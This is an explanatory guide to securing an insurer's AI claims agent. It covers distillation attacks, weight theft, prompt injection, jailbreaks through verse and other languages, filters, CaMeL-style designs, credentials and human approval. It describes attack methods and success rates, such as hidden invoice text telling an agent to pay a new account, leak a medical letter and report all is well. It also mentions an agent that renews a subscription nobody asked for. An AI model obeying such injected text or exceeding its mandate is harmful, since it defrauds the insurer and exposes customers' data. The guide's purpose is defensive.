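In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to copy its language model, Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts that month. TechSpot reports that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June. The Free Press Journal covers a later report in *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

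| Accused, in Anthropic's disclosures | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (February) | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June) | Over 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| Moonshot AI (May to July) | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

All the figures in the table come from Anthropic. Outsiders can't verify the number of exchanges without its logs, though it says industry partners corroborated some of the attributions in February. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation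 contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

The three laboratories accused in February had not responded when TechInformed reported the claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures. The article also includes the counterargument that American companies trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles, and it cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. This is a reason to doubt that the accusers are entitled to complain, but it doesn't show that the copying never happened.

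### Why query limits only slow copying

Suppose a developer allows each account 1,000 queries a day and a competitor wants a million answers. Collecting them would take 1,000 days with one account but ten days with 100 accounts. If the developer lowered the limit to 100 queries, the competitor would need 1,000 accounts to finish in ten days, but the lower limit would also inconvenience honest customers.

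By Anthropic's figures, the accounts it linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, far below a limit of 1,000. Anthropic also describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A network of that size could collect a million answers in a day if each account sent 50 queries.

A developer therefore has to find accounts that are being used together. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts on a narrow subject. It has also tightened identity checks on the types of account that fraudsters abused most. Resellers respond by replacing banned accounts and mixing copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Account controls also don't stop a competitor from buying logs of conversations from legitimate users, which Tom's Hardware reports is already happening.

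Query limits work much better for the insurer's classifier, where a gang that wanted decisions on 10,000 photos would have to file 10,000 claims.

### Guarding the weight files

Once someone has stolen the weights, the owner can't recall them. The basic defence is access control. The insurer should encrypt the files, let only the service that runs the model read them, require two people to approve any export, and log every access. The same rules have to cover backups and test copies, which are easy to forget.

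**Limits on outgoing data.** A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a server can enforce a low daily limit on what it sends out. A seven-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 GB. At 100 MB a day, a thief would need 140 days to send it out, or 35 after compressing it to a quarter of the size. But an image classifier with 25 million parameters at four bytes each is only 100 MB, so a thief could send it out in one day. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

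**Confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects a file on disk, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing keeps them in a protected area of the hardware that the operating system and the cloud provider's staff can't read. Before the owner releases the decryption key, the hardware signs a hash of the software it is running, and the owner checks that the hash matches the approved version. This protects against someone in the data centre trying to copy the weights, but not against distillation, because the approved software still answers the queries an attacker would use to train a copy.

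NIST's draft SP 800-239 applies similar ideas to AI data centres. A law firm's summary on Mondaq says the draft recommends confidential computing, least privilege and continuous checks on users and devices. The draft also says data centres should try to detect distillation. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, and NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. The draft lists insider threats but leaves personnel, buildings and the wider supply chain to related work, so a data centre following it would still need separate rules for vetting staff.

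In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, defined by the attackers each should withstand. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Few companies could reach the highest level alone. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority.

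The insurer can choose a lower level of security, enough to stop criminals and dishonest employees. Its agent began as a public model, but the weights fine-tuned on customers' emails need the same protection as the emails, because anyone who steals those weights can try to extract the emails with no limit on queries.

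## Handling hostile instructions in ordinary language

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no special access, only a way to put text in front of the model. The insurer's claims agent has to read what strangers write, and some of them will write instructions for it. A garage, for example, could put instructions in an invoice even if it can't steal the model's weights or poison its training data.

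### How an email becomes a command

Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise a customer's email. The insurer's software joins the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the email, in that order, into one sequence. The model then predicts each new token from the whole sequence. Developers usually put markers between the pieces, but the markers are tokens too, and the calculation has no separate step for commands or for the material to work on.

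A language model follows instructions because its training rewarded continuations that complied with instructions in the earlier text. If an email it is summarizing contains an instruction to send a customer's file to some address, a likely continuation may be a command that sends the file. A chatbot would only produce an odd summary, but an agent's software runs the command.

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system as a user, and indirect when it arrives in content the system reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes an indirect injection in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV so that a recruiter's model approves it.

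A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to break the usage rules its developer trained it to follow. A customer who persuades the agent to draft a forged medical letter has jailbroken it. If text that an attacker put in an invoice leads the agent to pay €500, that is prompt injection. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, because making such payments is the agent's job.

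### Why databases could fix this and language models can't

Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Most software queries databases in a language called SQL, and careless software builds a query by pasting the name a customer typed into the middle of a command. A customer can type punctuation that ends the name early, then add a command of their own, which the database runs.

A parameterised query prevents this. The software sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the name. It then treats whatever the customer types only as a name. This is possible because SQL has a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines what each part of a command does.

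In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) built this idea into a general approach, now known as language-theoretic security. They treat the valid inputs to any program as a formal language and want a parser, which works out the structure of an input, to reject everything outside that language before the rest of the software acts on it. Their database example, Dejector, takes a list of known good queries and cuts the SQL grammar down to the rules needed to produce them. It rejects any query those rules can't produce, even if the database would have accepted it.

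An input check has to be powerful enough for the language the input is written in. A simple pattern-matcher can confirm that a postcode has five digits, but not that every opening bracket has a partner when brackets may be nested to any depth. Sassaman and colleagues found that several published SQL checkers used models with this limitation, although the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, allows unlimited nesting in at least four places. For the most complex formal languages, no program can decide in every case whether an input is valid. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep input languages as simple as the job allows.

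The insurer can follow that advice for part of its work. If it needs only a date, an amount and an invoice number, its software can accept those in a fixed format, and a number can't contain a hidden instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and Hu, 2025) uses this principle in designs meant to stay safe even when an attack manipulates the model. But a customer's account of an accident has to stay in ordinary language, which has no grammar to mark which text the agent should treat as instructions.

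David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, which he thinks may never exist. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person who tricks it into using that authority. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

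He also cites SQL injection as a warning. The attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

Other researchers keep the comparison but reach much the same conclusion. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in a family of attacks that goes back to the buffer overflows of the 1990s, in which an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program. It cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably gave models a usable separation between instructions and data, and concludes that something outside the model must enforce one. Both sides accept that the database's remedy doesn't carry over, but they disagree about whether the comparison misleads developers.

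*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove mathematically that current models can't prevent every injection. The proof is for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them, so it might not apply to a new architecture. It also doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become.

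Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory, and engineers added protections later, including processors that tag memory by purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an equivalent for language models as an open research problem. It lists several questions, including what exactly "separating instructions from data" should mean.

### "Please forward this to accounts"

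Hostile instructions in ordinary language are hard to recognize because people use the same words to do different things. Speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, distinguishes a sentence's content from its force, which is what the speaker does by saying it. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) gives the example "the ice is thin", which can be a plain description but is a warning when said to children about to step onto a pond.

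Now suppose "please forward this to accounts" reaches the claims agent.

| Who wrote it, and where | Force | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A claims manager, in the agent's instructions | Command | Forward the document |
| A customer, above an attached invoice | Request | Send it to the insurer's own accounts department, if customers may ask for that |
| A garage manager to his own staff, in a thread the customer has passed on | Report of an instruction to someone else | Nothing |
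| A fraudster whose signature lists an outside address for "accounts" | Request made in order to steal | Refuse and alert an employee |

A perfect grammar of English would identify the same imperative in all four rows, but the right response depends on who is speaking, who they are addressing, what "this" and "accounts" refer to, and whether the speaker is entitled to ask. The email may contain clues to the first three, but it can't establish the fourth, because anyone can type that they are a claims manager. The software around the model, however, can identify which account someone logged in from.

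The insurer's agent should treat a request in a customer's email as evidence of what the customer wants, and ordinary software should decide whether a customer may have it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a common proposal that a model should follow no instructions in text labelled as data. The insurer can't adopt this proposal as it stands, because customers write to ask for things and an agent that ignored every request in an email would be useless.

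Hostile requests also don't have to look like commands. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Among prompts that asked for something, the share that did so indirectly rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. Among prompts from users who wanted a task done, the share that never named the task rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Some of these contained only a pasted document.

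Two language models did the first labelling and the researchers corrected it, but they did not calculate how often human annotators agreed. People also choose which conversations to share, and ChatGPT's users changed over those two years, so the trend may not reflect changing habits. The prompts still show how much people expect a model to infer. An attacker can exploit a model's ability to infer with a plain statement such as "our bank details have changed", which a garage that really has changed banks would also write.

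Short social cues can also affect which instruction a model follows when two conflict. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, gave five open-weight models 50 pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to argue for and against remote work. Without a cue, the models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. When the researchers added one of 400 such cues, averaging eight words, before the second instruction, the models followed only that instruction in 27% to 64% of cases, depending on the model.

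Meaningful phrases produced 43% to 233% more of these one-sided answers than nonsense text in the same place, so adding words doesn't fully explain the increase. Reminders of past favours, claims of administrator status and demands for priority worked best, and the ten most effective phrases succeeded 74% to 85% of the time. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' on all 200 that they checked by hand.

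The experiment shows that an unsupported claim of authority can affect what a model does. Because both instructions came in a single user message, it didn't test whether the same phrases would work in an email that the insurer had marked as untrusted.

### Verse, rewording and other languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples in plain prose, so a request in an unusual form may be too unlike those examples to trigger a refusal. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested this on 25 models from nine providers. They took 1,200 harmful English requests from a standard safety benchmark, had a language model rewrite them as verse, and sent each version to every model once.

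| Provider | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |
| All nine providers | 8.08% | 43.07% |

The gap varied far more between providers than the paper's word "universal" suggests. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

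Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people labelled a sample of 600. The paper reports strong agreement between the people and the judges. All three judges were also among the models under test, and one of them had written the verse. An answer could count as unsafe just for engaging willingly with the request, so the percentages don't measure how often an attacker would have received usable help. The percentages above come from the paper's tables, which conflict with some figures in its text.

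The experiment doesn't isolate verse as the cause either, because the rewriting added metaphor and imagery, which can hide what a request is about. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), the rewriting model was explicitly told to mask the original request. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, then gave unsafe answers to 563 of 1,200 requests in verse and 125 of 1,197 in prose. On a separate set with 20 requests in each form, the counts were seven for verse and six for prose, but that set is too small to be conclusive. A fairer test would compare verse with prose that disguised the request equally well.

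Geng and colleagues found large differences between phrases that made the same kind of appeal, so a model's resistance to one wording of an attack is poor evidence that it will resist another.

There is less evidence on languages. Bisconti and colleagues list the use of languages with little training text as a known way around refusals, but they tested prompts only in English and Italian and didn't compare dialects. *Imperative Interference* (2026) found that the same instructions affected models differently depending on the language. It attributes this to the imperative, which carries more social authority in some languages than in others.

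An insurer with customers who write in several languages or dialects should therefore test each one separately. Suppose 95% of its test attacks are emails in German and 2% of those succeed, while 5% are emails in Turkish and 40% of those succeed. The combined success rate is only 3.9%, so the insurer could miss the serious weakness in Turkish. If none of 300 varied attacks in one language succeeds, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%.

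The models in the verse experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and developers repair published weaknesses. Geng and colleagues mention an earlier set of persuasion attacks that no longer worked on updated models by the time its creators released it. But the wider problem remained in April 2026. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) reports that most leading models refuse openly harmful requests at high rates, but that single messages rewritten in a literary or philosophical style still often succeed across many model families. These results may not hold for models released since then.

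### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The usual order is the system prompt, then the user's request, then text from tools, emails and web pages. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranking one.

StruQ is a stricter version that sends instructions and data through separate channels and uses a model trained to follow instructions only from the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) calls the idea strong but notes that it requires retraining the model and changing how software sends text to it. An organisation that rents a closed model often can't do either. The insurer could, because it has its agent's weights, but it would have to repeat the work each time it changed models.

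Some evidence suggests that training helps. In the experiment with conflicting instructions, Kimi K2 followed the favoured one in 40% of cases, compared with 60% and 64% for two Qwen models. Geng and colleagues suggest that Kimi's training for work as an agent may have taught it to distinguish instructions from information returned by tools, but the models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. In an earlier study by the same researchers, models often failed to follow the ranking between system and user messages, and a claim to be the model's supervisor could override it.

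Training can make the model less likely to obey the wrong source, but it can't rule this out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that an attacker can search automatically for inputs that still work. The insurer is particularly exposed because its model is open-weight, so attackers can run that search on their own copy and send only the input that worked.

### Marking untrusted text

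Marking takes less work because it needs no retraining. The software puts a label or a pair of tags around each email and adds a standing instruction to treat the marked text as information. It must also remove any copies of those tags from the email, or an attacker could write a false closing tag and continue as if the email had ended.

David C cites work by Microsoft in which marking made injection harder, and says that even simple tags can help. But according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and warnings don't create a hard security boundary. Unlike a parser, which has to respect the boundary of a parameterised query, a model only tends to respect a tag, and other words in the same sequence can weaken that tendency.

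Results for marking depend on how a test defines failure. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the model responds to the injected instruction instead of treating it as data. Under that definition, a summary is safe whether it mentions the strange instruction or leaves it out. The insurer would prefer a summary that mentions it, so that an employee can investigate.

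### Filtering incoming messages

A detection filter examines text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The simplest and weakest kind is a list of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can evade by rewording the request. Better filters use a second model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 studies published up to August 2025. Defences that screen or clean the input detected 60% to 80% of attacks, while attacks on unprotected systems could succeed more than 90% of the time. Some more elaborate designs stopped up to 95% of known kinds of attack but did worse on new ones. The studies used different models and attacks, so these ranges are only a rough guide to how well a particular filter would work.

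A detection rate is of little use to the insurer without the false-alarm rate. Suppose hidden text causes all ten frauds that succeed in an average month, and a filter catches 70% of the 50 hostile claims. If it catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, it prevents seven frauds and saves €3,500. Checking each alarm costs €5 of an employee's time, and the employee always recognises a real attack.

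| Honest claims wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Share of all alarms that are false | Cost of checking all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 74% | About €670 |
| 5% | About 500 | 93% | About €2,660 |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 97% | About €5,150 |

The filter pays for itself as long as it wrongly flags no more than about 6.7% of honest claims. Staff may stop reading alarms carefully well before that point, because at a false-alarm rate of 5% only one alarm in 15 is real. Holding back honest claims also delays payments to customers, and the table doesn't include the effect of those delays.

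Attackers can also rewrite a message and resend it. If each version independently has a 30% chance of passing the filter, at least one of five would pass about 83% of the time. Repeated alarms from one customer would reveal such an attacker, so the insurer should count alarms per customer rather than judge each message in isolation. Detection rates are likely to be lower in tests by attackers who know about the filter than in tests on old examples.

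In a 2011 discussion of network intrusion detection, Sassaman and colleagues described a deeper weakness. A detector protects a program only if it interprets each input the way the program does. A small filter trained mainly on English may not understand an invoice in Finnish that the agent's larger model can read. The same can happen with verse, spelling mistakes or text inside a picture. Using the agent's own model as the filter would narrow this gap, but text that fools the agent might also fool the filter.

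The insurer should still mark every email, prefer a model trained to rank its sources, and add a filter if it raises few enough false alarms on the insurer's own claims. The 70% filter alone cuts the expected loss from €5,000 a month to €1,500. A newly worded instruction that got past all three defences in every hostile claim could still cost €25,000, because none of them changes what the agent is allowed to pay.

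## Limiting what a compromised model can do

Filters and training only make successful injections rarer, so the insurer has to plan for the ones that get through. It is safest to assume that anyone who emails the agent can choose what its model writes next. Security then depends on what the surrounding software does with that output.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend building each agent for one application and restricting it to that use.

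### Three ingredients of data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The insurer's agent has all three, because it reads customer records, opens strangers' attachments and sends email. An attacker needs untrusted content to deliver an instruction, private data to steal and a way to get that data out.

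It is easy to overlook the routes by which an agent can leak data. If the agent's software loads pictures from web addresses, hidden text can make the model put a policy number in an address, where the website's owner can read the number. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen affected products, including Slack and ChatGPT. He says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave.

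| What the insurer removes | How | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent can't open customer records | Employees have to check whether each policy covers the damage |
| Untrusted content | The agent reads only messages from employees | Employees have to read 10,000 claims a month themselves |
| The way out | The agent can write only to the customer's address on file | Employees have to handle letters to garages, doctors and other insurers |

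According to course slides from UT Austin, the task often requires one of the three, so the designer has to remove another. Claims come from strangers, so the insurer can't avoid untrusted content. Restricting where the agent can send information interferes least with the insurer's work.

Stopping data theft doesn't stop fraudulent payments, which require no stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these payments by widening two of the three properties, so that the second also includes access to sensitive systems, such as a payment service, and the third also includes changing anything, such as a bank balance. An agent may have at most two of the properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give its user false information.

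### Six designs and what they still allow

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions. The table applies them to the insurer.

| Design | What the agent does | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Matches a request to one of a few ready-made actions and never sees the results | Set off the wrong ready-made action |
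| Plan then execute | Lists its actions before opening an email, then takes only those | Change the details of a listed action, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | Uses a separate model call to read each invoice and return only a number | Falsify the number for its own invoice |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads untrusted text with another that has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
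| Code then execute | Writes a program that calls tools and reader models, then runs it | Falsify the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question before writing the answer | Change the query |

A fixed plan prevents extra actions but doesn't make the planned ones safe. If a manager asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a colleague, text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. A plan that permits broad actions is riskier. If it lets the agent search for and move files, hidden text could lead it to copy confidential files to a public drive.

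In the dual LLM design, the planning model can use a value without seeing it. For example, the reader model finds an email address, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The planning model writes a command containing `$VAR`, and the software inserts the real address when it runs the command. The planning model therefore never reads anything the attacker wrote. But an attacker who fools the reader model can still make it hide confidential information in a draft reply with invisible characters, so the reader model should have access only to the documents it needs.

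### CaMeL, from request to action

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels and policy checks to the dual LLM design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to pay the invoice on claim 4471.

1. **A trusted request becomes a program.** The planning model sees the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

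```
invoice = read_attachment(claim=4471)
amount  = ask_reader("Find the total", invoice, number)
account = customer_record(4471).bank_account
pay(account, amount)
```

2. **Ordinary software runs the program.** This software, the interpreter, calls the tools. Neither model can call them directly.

3. **The reader model extracts the amount.** It has no tools, and its answer has to be a number. Hidden text can make the number wrong, but it can't add a line to the program.

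4. **The interpreter labels every value.** A label records where the value came from and who may read it. Here, `amount` came from a stranger's attachment and `account` from the insurer's database. When the program calculates a new value from old ones, the new value inherits their origins.

5. **A policy check precedes each tool call.** The policy is a small function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The insurer could accept an amount from an invoice but accept a bank account only from its own database. If the planner had written a program that took the account number from the invoice, the check would block the payment.

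The record of who may read a value protects confidentiality in the same way. If only the customer and claims staff may read a medical letter, the policy can block an email sending it to a garage.

Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several other systems that use it, including FIDES and SafeFlow. It also describes a more permissive version that lets an agent work with untrusted data but blocks that data from specific dangerous actions.

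### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools while attackers plant instructions in the data those tools return. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own design, Randori. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attacks three times.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in finished runs |
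|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

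With policy checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, compared with 67% to 71% with the checks off. The runs without policy checks still kept the planner away from untrusted text, so they don't show how an undefended agent would have done. Separating the models in this way was enough to stop all but five of 622 attacks. On this benchmark, the policy checks therefore prevented few additional attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

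That doesn't justify leaving out the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that a program for the honest task would not normally use, so separating the models was usually enough to defeat it. An attacker who understood the design would concentrate on the other 47. The insurer's agent pays people as part of its job, so most attacks on it would be of this kind, which is harder to stop.

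With only sixteen tasks, CaMeL's 37.5% also has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. But TypeGuard, a separate system with similar checks, showed the same pattern on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. It completed 15 of 21 without its policies and eight with them, and CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TypeGuard's creators say many of the tasks require information to move in ways that no secure policy would allow.

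Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. For example, a program might set a public variable, `rich`, to true, then change it to false if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never labels `rich` as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker could exploit this only if the planner wrote such a program, which is unlikely if the request comes from an honest employee.

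### Designs from 2026

Randori closes such gaps with rules for labels, and Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the rules are correct. Randori first tests its program in a simulated bank until the program works, so errors caused by real untrusted data never reach the planner. The planner can also approve the use of particular untrusted values in advance. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a friend using details on the friend's website, the program can mark those details as acceptable.

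Without these advance approvals, Randori with Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36. Advance approval also allowed both successful attacks. In each, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't prevent this, because the agent did what the user asked with the document the user named. An employee who tells the insurer's agent to "pay whatever the invoice says" creates the same risk.

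Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take and checks each path against rules such as "every payment follows an approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. Checking first avoids wasting an hour of work when the last step is refused. The map simplifies loops, so the test can reject some safe programs. CaMeL also still has to check actual values during the run.

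Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to restrict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program before the agent saw the screen, with branches for events such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. The restricted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

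Attackers could still steer those agents down the wrong branch. In one attack, the agent clicked a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, which took it to the attacker's website. A policy check is hard to write here because "click at this point" could mean anything from closing a window to deleting a file. The insurer should therefore give its agent a payment tool with named fields rather than control of a banking website.

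### Restricted tools and isolated execution

The tool's fields determine what an attacker can change. If the tool is `pay(account, amount)`, an attacker who fools the model can choose the account. If it is `pay_claim(claim_number, amount)`, ordinary software looks up the account, so the model cannot supply a different one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* also recommends that sensitive tools offer a preview, ask for confirmation and let the operator undo the action. A bank transfer is hard to undo, so the insurer could hold each payment for a few hours.

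Read-only tools can also do harm. A database search, for example, can expose sensitive fields, run up costs or produce misleading results, as *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) points out. It proposes a broker, software between the model and the database that accepts only approved query templates and limits how long each query runs and how many rows it returns. The paper does not claim that the broker works in production. For the insurer, one template that returns a single policy by claim number would cover most of the agent's lookups.

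Isolated execution, or sandboxing, runs a program with limited access to files and networks. A file sandbox can stop an agent from reading passwords elsewhere on the computer, and a network sandbox can stop it from sending data to an unapproved site. Data can still leak through an approved site, as in Mandiant's test, where an assistant copied private code to an attacker's GitHub account. The insurer should therefore approve a specific account or address, not a whole website.

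Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. The insurer's document reader needs no internet access, so its sandbox should be simple.

### Identity and short-lived credentials

If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the records can't show whether the agent or the employee made a payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording the agent's software, the running program, the task and the person who started it.

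Permissions should narrow as work passes from one component to the next. When an employee starts a task, the system issues a token, a digital pass that records the person, the agent and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action. For claim 4471, the reader's credential might open that claim's attachments for ten minutes, while the payment service's credential allows one payment of up to €500. A component that delegates work should not be able to pass on more access than it has.

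This limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. With a permanent password for the payment service, a thief who made 1,000 payments of €500 before anyone noticed could take €500,000 from the insurer. With the credential for claim 4471, the thief could take at most €500. Keeping credentials out of the text the model reads also prevents an injection from making the model repeat them.

To stop a compromised agent, the insurer has to refuse it new credentials, end its current tasks and cancel the credentials it already has. The last step is easy to forget, but credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if someone does.

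An agent can have permission to use a tool and still use it in an unacceptable way. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription and pays to renew it. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked it to make. A credential restricted to paying approved invoices would prevent this.

### Approval prompts and tired people

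Asking a person to confirm each action is a less reliable last resort than it seems, because people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

According to a second-hand account by Hyrax, people testing Claude Code blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session.

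Anthropic ran the test and had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic mode works. The classifier also missed about one command in nine, and an attacker could look for wording that fools it. But the decline during long sessions fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warning that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. An insurer that needs approval should therefore ask once about a whole payment, with the evidence beside it, rather than about each database lookup.

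### Redesigning the claims agent

The insurer doesn't need a planning model for routine claims, because nearly all of them follow the same steps. Its engineers can write the program once, test it and run it on every claim.

1. A reader model with no tools opens the email and attachments for one claim. It returns an invoice number, a date, an amount, a type of damage chosen from a list and a short summary.
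2. Ordinary software checks that the claim belongs to the sender's account and that the policy covers the damage.
3. The payment service takes the payee's account from the customer record, which lists the customer's own account or that of a garage employees have verified. Customers can change their details only by logging in and confirming the change.
4. An employee approves any payment that is above €500, follows a recent change of account or is the second on the same claim.
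5. Standard replies go only to the customer's address on file. Employees send everything else.

Now suppose an unverified garage emails a genuine invoice for €180 on claim 4471. Hidden white text tells the agent to pay €500 to a new account, email the customer's medical letter to an outside address and report that everything is in order.

| Stage | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model that reads the hidden text can also pay and send email | The model that reads the hidden text has no tools |
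| Payment | The model requests €500 for the new account, and the software pays because the amount is within the limit | The software ignores the new account and uses the one in the customer record |
| Medical letter | The model finds the letter and emails it to the attacker | The reader can't open the customer record or send email |
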